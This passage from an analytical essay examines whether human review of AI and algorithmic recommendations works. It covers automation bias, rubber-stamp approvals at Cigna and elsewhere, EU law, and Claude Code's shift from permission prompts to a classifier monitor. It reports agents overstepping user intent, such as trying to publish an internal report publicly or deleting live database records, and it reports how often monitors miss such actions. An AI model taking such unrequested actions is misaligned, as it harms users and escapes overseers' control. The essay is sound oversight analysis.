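1. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can read them, and keeps asking for approval.
2. The person turns to shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.
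3. The agent does the work, so the person gets less practice and loses track of what is going on.
4. The person becomes worse at spotting serious mistakes, and relies on the agent even more.

The evidence is better for the first two steps than for the last two. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who say they struggle to stay engaged, and early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay with a model's help is different from spending months reviewing an agent's work, and reduced connectivity doesn't by itself show that someone has lost a skill. A direct test would measure what share of errors the same reviewers catch before and after a long period of overseeing agents.

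One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but rapid change also weakens Mitchell and colleagues' case, because findings about today's agents may not apply to later ones.

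Others think the solution is better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and they propose several such improvements themselves. But they argue that explanations only help people who are still paying attention, and that no improvement to the display will eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

The last objection is that well-designed agents will eventually need no oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown that this is achievable, and that training agents to please their users won't achieve it, because users like fluent, confident answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. They don't address the more modest possibility that agents improve enough for review to cost more than it saves. In that case, a firm might accept everything they say about tired reviewers and conclude that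 it should get rid of the reviewers.

### What has been tested as a remedy

Warning people about automation bias has had some success. In a second flight-simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka taught some of them about errors of omission and commission before they started. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students with the usual training. The warning didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

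Other measures in that experiment made no significant difference. Some students were told to verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. Some worked in pairs, but the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so this was a weak test of a second reviewer. In the study of professional pilots, making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect either. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

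Explanations have not reliably helped people judge recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't remove the effect. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments explaining the assertions didn't help programmers overall. With inaccurate or incomplete comments, the programmers were less accurate than with good comments and more confident than with no comments. These results cast doubt on Karnofsky's expectation that a planning tool's summary would let its user reject a bad plan.

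Another idea is to make people decide before they see the advice, which should prevent anchoring. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made participants decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. They didn't eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A firm that sells planning tools would have to persuade its customers to accept features they dislike.

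People sometimes accept wrong recommendations even after making their own decision. The dermatology doctors had all recorded their own answers before they saw the model's. So had the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, they changed sides 67 times to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so neither measured how much deciding first helped. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, compared the two orders. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than without it whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone in either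 case.

A more radical approach is to have the person and the machine work separately, then combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models beat either kind alone because the people and the models made different mistakes. This is promising for diagnosis, where everyone answers the same question. But it is hard to see how to average two plans for closing a factory, and producing a second plan by hand would cost far more than reviewing the first.

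Planted errors are useful mainly for measurement. If a tool errs once in a thousand times, a firm needs about 10,000 recommendations to see how a reviewer handles ten real errors, but it could plant ten errors in a week. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of errors would catch five or fewer out of ten only about one time in 600, so a score that low would be a strong sign that they had stopped checking. In one such measurement, Anthropic found that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

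Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. It is less clear whether planting errors also makes reviewers better at catching real ones. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted kind. Bainbridge also warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it.

For many of Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals, nobody has yet measured the effect on catch rates with AI agents. These include having employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, and regularly have them do the underlying work without AI. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues also propose software that tracks how long people spend on each review and shows them questions such as "what evidence would change your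 mind?" They acknowledge that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance. It could also backfire, since a reviewer being timed can leave the window open and do something else.

Nearly all of these remedies make review slower or more expensive, so whether a firm adopts them depends on the same calculation as before. If a tool errs 1% of the time and each error costs $2,000, raising the catch rate from 36% to 57%, as Skitka's warning did, saves an average of $4.20 per recommendation. If the tool errs 0.1% of the time, it saves 42 cents.

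## When does human approval stop being a real check?

A firm that finds careful review too expensive may still keep the reviewer because a law, a contract or its own rules require a person's signature. The firm then has a reason to keep even a reviewer whose catch rate in the review inequality is zero, and to use as little of that person's time as possible. The result is rubber-stamp approval, meaning approval given without an examination that could have led to refusal. On paper, the computer still acts only with a person's approval (level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation), but in practice almost every recommendation goes ahead.

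### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Many US states require a doctor at the insurance company to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Software called PXDX had marked these claims for denial because the patient's diagnosis wasn't on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or procedure.

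Cigna's internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes a file, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

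Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, explained that Cigna had been paying small claims unread because of the cost of review. Having a nurse and a doctor read a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected saving.

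Wrong denials cost Cigna little. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. It rejected his first appeal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if every appeal succeeded, wrongly denying a $350 claim would cost it an average of $17.50 in repayments, plus the expense of handling appeals.

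Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the review came after treatment, nobody was denied care. It also said it was incorrect that doctors denied claims without examining them, but wouldn't elaborate. ProPublica gives no figure for how often a doctor refused to sign, and couldn't establish how many claims the system approved.

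Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plan said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that this was true because doctors controlled PXDX. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed on 31 March 2025. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes his finding that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd was deciding whether the case could continue and did not rule on whether Cigna had broken the law. He found that three plaintiffs couldn't sue over PXDX because Cigna had evidence that it hadn't used PXDX to deny their claims. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*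 (2025).

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule that would have them still arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

### Job centres in Poland and target lists in Gaza

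The Cigna figures include the time per decision but not the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. An override rate is available for Poland's job centres, though not a time per decision. From 2014, their software scored each unemployed person's answers to a set of questions and assigned the person to one of three groups, which determined what help they could get. People in the third group could get very little. Officially the software only advised, and clerks could change the group, but they did so in 0.58% of cases.

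The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, campaigned against the system, while the labour ministry defended it as a way to fit help to people's needs. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation, instead of a statute, specified what data to collect. The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks were really deciding anything. Parliament abolished the profiling the following year.

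The most serious allegations concern the Israeli military. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the report, the army knew from a sample of several hundred names that about 10% were wrong. Confirming the target's sex could catch few of those errors, because most people the system might mistake for a militant, such as a policeman or someone with the same name as a militant, would also be men.

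The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Analysts could have received that instruction and still acted under pressure as the officers described, but the army's description of the system contradicts the officers' account. No court is publicly known to have tested either account. There is no published override rate, and the people on the list had no practical way to learn they were on it.

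The evidence in these cases is uneven. Cigna's figures come from company records, Poland's from official statistics, and the Israeli ones from anonymous testimony that the institution disputes.

### How organisations produce rubber stamps

Automation bias is part of the explanation, but an organisation can get the same result from reviewers who would gladly disagree with the machine.

The simplest cause is volume. If a careful check takes t minutes and n recommendations arrive each hour, one reviewer can carefully check at most 60/(n × t) of them. With five-minute checks and 120 recommendations an hour, that is 10%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors when careful would catch about 9% overall, unless they can tell which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. They could instead spend 30 seconds on each of the 120, but this helps only if the errors are visible that quickly. *Risks and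 controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of AI agents can fail.

Quotas make this worse by rewarding speed or agreement. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, managers had limited how far staff could disagree with the algorithm before anyone looked at a patient.

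Blame can discourage refusals even without a quota. Suppose a clerk's supervisor treats a mistaken refusal as four times as bad as a mistaken approval, because the clerk can share the blame for an approval with the software. A clerk who only wants to avoid blame will then refuse only when at least 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong, and so will approve some that they think are probably wrong. Accounts of the Polish system mention this fear of repercussions from supervisors, along with a lack of time and a belief that the process was objective.

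Reviewers also need enough information to disagree. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent to them for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, an executive at a network equipment company, describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network at night and makes three further changes without flagging them in its log. The person who reads the log in the morning sees a successful repair and moves on. Nispel concludes that people should judge outcomes instead of approving each action, which suits his company because it sells network automation. But someone who judged the outcome by the same log would also have missed the three changes.

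These causes need different remedies. More staff would help with volume but not with blame, and extra time won't help reviewers spot errors in files they haven't been sent.

### When European law treats advice as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, and can give their own view and contest the result.

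A firm might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person who signs everything. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. Under these, a token gesture doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Amsterdam's court of appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app was little more than a symbolic act.

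The EU's highest court, the CJEU, went further in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a German woman who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA, a credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely she was to repay. When she asked how it had done so, SCHUFA gave her a broad outline and withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions, an argument the maker of any planning tool might also make.

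The court rejected that defence in these steps:

1. A "decision" can be any act that significantly affects a person, which is broad enough to include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.
4. The score therefore played "a determining role", and producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

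The judges worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. They also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The judgment didn't outlaw credit scores, since an exception might cover them.

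Under this reasoning, a system's legal status depends on what people do with its output, and a tool can become a decision-maker without any change to its code. The result is fragile for the same reason. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The court didn't specify how often lenders must follow a score before it becomes decisive, so a lender that departs from it in one case out of ten might or might not be safe. Article 22 also protects only individuals. It has nothing to do with a tool that recommends which server to shut down or which shares to sell. (The EU's separate AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.)

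Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states at first dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Part of it returned in a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Like the present law, the draft includes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it adds that a firm may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

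This addition concerns the exception for contracts. On a strict reading of the current law, a lender that could employ loan officers would struggle to show that automation is "necessary". Under the draft, being able to employ them wouldn't rule out automation. Applicants could still ask for a human review afterwards, but that protects only those who ask. If borrowers asked as rarely as Cigna expected its patients to appeal, 95% of wrong refusals would stand.

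On 21 October 2026, member states agreed on their negotiating position, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. The policies depend on people spotting the software's mistakes, and Green reviewed evidence that they mostly can't. He concluded that such policies leave the software's flaws in place while giving officials a reason to adopt tools that the public might otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the blame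 falls on the clerk who approved the decision rather than the people who built or bought the software.

Poland is a good example. Officials could call the profiling advisory, which was formally true as long as clerks had a button to change the result.

Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and get public approval before using it. This would be hard to copy in the private sector, where the public has no vote on an insurer's software, although a regulator could ask for the same evidence.

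Even a badly observed rule requiring human approval arguably gives people something to enforce. Cigna's patients got past the motion to dismiss because their plan promised a medical director's decision. If the plan had promised only a software check, they would have had no broken promise to sue over. The woman who was refused a loan in Germany also relied on a rule about human decisions. But enforcement is slow. The patients had no verdict more than three years after the Cigna suit began, and few people would fight that long over a $350 bill.

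Green's evidence also comes largely from reviewers working under ordinary conditions, so it doesn't rule out that human review could work under a different arrangement. A rule could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors instead of requiring a signature. That would answer much of his objection, because an agency whose reviewers fell short could no longer use their approval as an excuse. On this view, the problem is that current rules never check whether the review works.

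### Telling real review from a rubber stamp

Institutions sometimes defend a system by pointing out that its reviewers agree with nearly everything it recommends. A high approval rate is compatible with both excellent and worthless review. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations stopped | Approval rate |
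|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Finds half the errors | 50 | 50 | 99% |
| Refuses one in a hundred at random | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The approval rate would be the same if the third reviewer replaced the first. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that the review is a sham, because a careful person will approve nearly everything from a tool that is nearly always right. The SCHUFA judgment relied on something close to an approval rate, which made sense for the question before the court. How often banks follow a score shows how much the score affects people's lives, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the bank is using their own judgment.

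An outsider such as a regulator, a court or an insurer can learn more from the override rate if there is also an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate.

In Poland, experienced counsellors could have applied this by interviewing a random sample of unemployed people without seeing the software's result. If they had found that the software put 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks would have caught only about 12% of the errors (0.58 ÷ 5), even if every change they made was right. If it put only 0.58% in the wrong group, the clerks might have caught every error. The counsellors would make mistakes too, so the estimate would be rough, but it would be good enough to distinguish a catch rate of 12% from one of 90%.

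Review time can expose a sham but can't prove that a review is real. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Five minutes is enough to read some files, but a reviewer might spend that time on something else. An outsider should look at the spread of times as well as the average. A doctor who spends one second on each of 99 claims and ten minutes on the hundredth averages about seven seconds, which may be sensible if the hundredth is the unusual one.

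An auditor could also measure the catch rate by planting errors, such as recommendations to deny claims that plainly ought to be paid. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 79% and 96%. The errors have to resemble real ones, and the reviewers mustn't know when to expect them. The auditor also needs a reliable way to stop each planted recommendation before anyone carries it out. That is easy for an insurance claim, but planting an innocent person's name in a list of military targets would be indefensible.

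The last test is whether the reviewer has the authority to refuse. An outside auditor can examine past refusals to see whether the action stopped, whether a manager reversed the refusal, and whether the reviewer's rating or pay suffered. The auditor can also check what the system does when the reviewer doesn't respond in time. If the action goes ahead anyway, a reviewer with a long queue can't stop the actions they don't reach before the deadline. If there are few refusals to examine, reviewers may lack the authority to refuse, or the tool's recommendations may simply be good. To find out, the auditor can tell a few reviewers to refuse some sound recommendations on purpose and see whether those refusals stand.

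## How did AI assistants move from answering to acting?

There is no public figure for how often Cigna's doctors refused to sign a denial, but companies that make AI agents can count every approval and refusal their users give, and some have published the results. The fullest record is for Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. In early 2026, it asked the user by default before running any command. By late November, another AI model reviewed the commands by default instead.

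### The loop that makes an agent

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply with text. A programmer who wanted to use its code had to copy the code, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. When people asked ChatGPT what to do, it served as a planning tool, recommending steps that they had to carry out themselves.

A short program can do the copying and pasting. In simplified form it looks like this:

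```
history = [task]
while True:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply.action is None:
        break
    if user_approves(reply.action):
        result = run(reply.action)
    else:
        result = "The user refused."
    history += [reply, result]
```

In each round the model receives everything that has happened so far. It replies either with a final answer, which ends the loop, or with an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the user approves, the program runs the command and adds the output to the history for the next round. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

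This is nearly the master program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. The model itself still only produces text, and the loop turns that text into actions. Human review is one condition in the loop, `user_approves`. A developer can delete it or substitute a different reviewer without changing the model.

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which put a loop like this around OpenAI's GPT-4 model. It asked the user to authorise each command by typing "y", but the user could also authorise a batch of commands in advance or start the program in a "continuous" mode that never asked. Its instructions advised against using continuous mode. Auto-GPT quickly became very popular, but it disappointed many users by repeating itself or getting stuck. Tallinn was right that the master program would be trivial to write, but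 it wasn't much use until companies had trained models that could stay on track through a long task.

OpenAI made the loop more dependable in June 2023 by introducing "function calling". It trained its models to request actions in a fixed format that a program can read, so developers no longer had to extract commands from prose.

### Browser agents and overnight runs

Many early tools only fetched information, such as search results. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so it could send a message or place an order on almost any website. In a report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the limits OpenAI set. Users had to confirm actions with real-world consequences and watch while Operator worked on sensitive sites such as email, and Operator declined some high-risk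 tasks.

OpenAI still requires a person to approve spending. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced a payment feature for ChatGPT's shopping agent in November. Before each purchase, the user reviews the seller, items and total, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. People buy things much less often than programming agents run commands, and a wrong purchase costs the user money at once, so this check is easier to justify under the review inequality.

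Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, a month after Operator. Anthropic found that the median turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users trusting Claude Code more or attempting bigger tasks.

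By August 2026 some users were leaving agents to work overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review. An agent that needs permission for each command can't work overnight unless someone stays up to give it.

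Users have kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. Karnofsky had almost the reverse in mind, with the machine planning and the person acting.

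### Advice that other programs read

People can also stop reviewing a planning tool's recommendations without any change to the tool. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, point out that designers of recommendation systems have assumed for two decades that a person would read the recommendations. Now a customer may send an agent to compare flights, and the agent may book one without showing the customer the list.

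Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify expect people to delegate most readily when they can state their preferences in advance, a program can check the result, and little is at stake. An agent can reorder the usual printer paper by itself, but it might share the choice of a family's health insurance with its user and would play only a small part in planning a honeymoon. The researchers argue about where delegation makes sense and don't measure how often it happens.

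The word "oracle" has become less reassuring for a similar reason. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) analyses systems that receive a question and return an answer, but may run a loop of their own in between. Such a system might search the web, rewrite files or change a database before answering, and the program that sent the question receives only the answer.

Wang notes that after a wrong answer from an ordinary oracle, the user usually only has to ask another question. An agentic oracle may instead take an irreversible step that puts the goal out of reach, which Wang calls "goal loss". Anyone who assumes a system is safe because it only answers questions would therefore need to check what actions it can take before it answers.

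### A prompt for every action

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's original default was to ask the user for permission before every file change and every shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk. Users could turn off all of these requests with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

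Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and by August 2026 the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests many users were clicking without reading. But most commands are harmless, so attentive users would also approve nearly all of them.

Users' settings are better evidence that they found the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules were narrow, but 5% of users allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly stricter in practice, since a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about a percentage point a week. A quarter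 of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off completely.

Many users had already turned off their own review prompts before Anthropic changed the default. They evidently thought the prompts weren't worth the trouble, but they may have been wrong. A developer who had never lost a database could easily have underestimated the risk.

People also gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw Claude Code, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action.

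That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of a safety check. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also have to notice a problem in time to interrupt, and a command that deletes a folder may finish within a second. The comparison is also weak because people who go on to use a product 750 times may have trusted it more from the start.

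The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because a model classified the actions and tended to label them as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

### A machine in the reviewer's place

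Anthropic's answer to the prompts was "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In terms of the loop, it replaced `user_approves` with `classifier_approves`. It took about eight months to go from an optional preview to the normal setting:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview to customers on its Team plan |
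| 10 July | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most other Claude apps will get it as the default the following week |
| Late November | It is the default for terminal sessions on every plan, including those for large companies |

The last step has exceptions. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that organisations with settings for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Users who had already chosen another mode can keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

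As Anthropic described the design at first, an action passed through these stages:

1. Claude Code allowed actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, without asking the classifier. Programmers can normally undo such edits.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flagged an action, the classifier looked at it again and reasoned about it before deciding.
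4. If it still blocked the action, the agent received the reason and tried to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user got permission prompts again.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of those commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human reviewers do see explanations and citations, which can mislead them.

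In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, Anthropic found that it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

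Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been carefully approving every action by hand. It intended the mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off the approval prompts.

### Testing 1,053 human reviewers

By August, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that the classifier did better than a typical person. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research company to work on a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

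The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The overlap between the two can be worked out from the published totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If both the classifier and these testers had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands. That is only six more than the classifier would have caught alone, and it would have required a human decision on every prompt.

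The testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits Bainbridge's point about how quickly attention fades. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts might simply have been people who clicked quickly.

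Developers might do better at their own desks. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had little reason to care and might not have known which folders mattered. An engineer who sees a command to erase a database their own company depends on is more likely to stop. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and Anthropic says real users can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. A more realistic test would put the same harmless imitations into developers' own projects.

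Anthropic is also not a neutral judge, because it makes the classifier and earns more when agents run for longer. But it hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for dangerous actions the classifier would miss. After Anthropic made improvements, the share missed in Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%, including on cases Anthropic had never seen. One advantage of a machine reviewer is that its makers can test it thousands of times and improve every copy at once, though this also means every copy can share a fault.

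Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that routine permission prompts give weak protection. It is much weaker evidence about an expert reviewing a few important actions with time to think.

### Harm and output in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

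These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. Then such harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

People also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when working on live systems. He weighs the time saved against what could go wrong "and how catastrophic that would be", which is close to the review inequality. Anthropic recommends the same precaution. If many users follow it, sessions with manual approval will contain more harm even if manual approval is the better safeguard. A model's grades of harm may also be wrong, but that would bias the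 comparison only if the errors differed between the two modes.

Auto mode's effect on output is equally uncertain. By Anthropic's count, business customers using it submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a project), but these customers chose the mode themselves.

Much of the human review has moved to pull requests. A programmer who no longer approves each command can still read the finished code before it becomes part of the product. This review is a check on the code, and it is more convenient because it happens only once, at the end. But it doesn't protect against what the agent did along the way, such as deleting a shared folder or publishing a password.

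### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's "plan mode" is effectively a planning tool inside an agent. When users switch to it, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal without changing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, but only 3% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action.

The difference doesn't mean that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. Many of the rejections are probably requests for another approach and have little to do with safety, because the option for refusing a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change. A single command is also more likely to be acceptable, because it usually serves a goal the user has already chosen.

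Still, the 39% shows that people read some of what an AI gives them. Users see plans only rarely, and a plan is written in ordinary language about something they have an opinion on. A command that changes a folder's permissions may be the fortieth of the afternoon, and the user may not know what it does. This supports asking people to make fewer, larger decisions, although nobody has measured whether they catch dangerous plans more often than dangerous commands.

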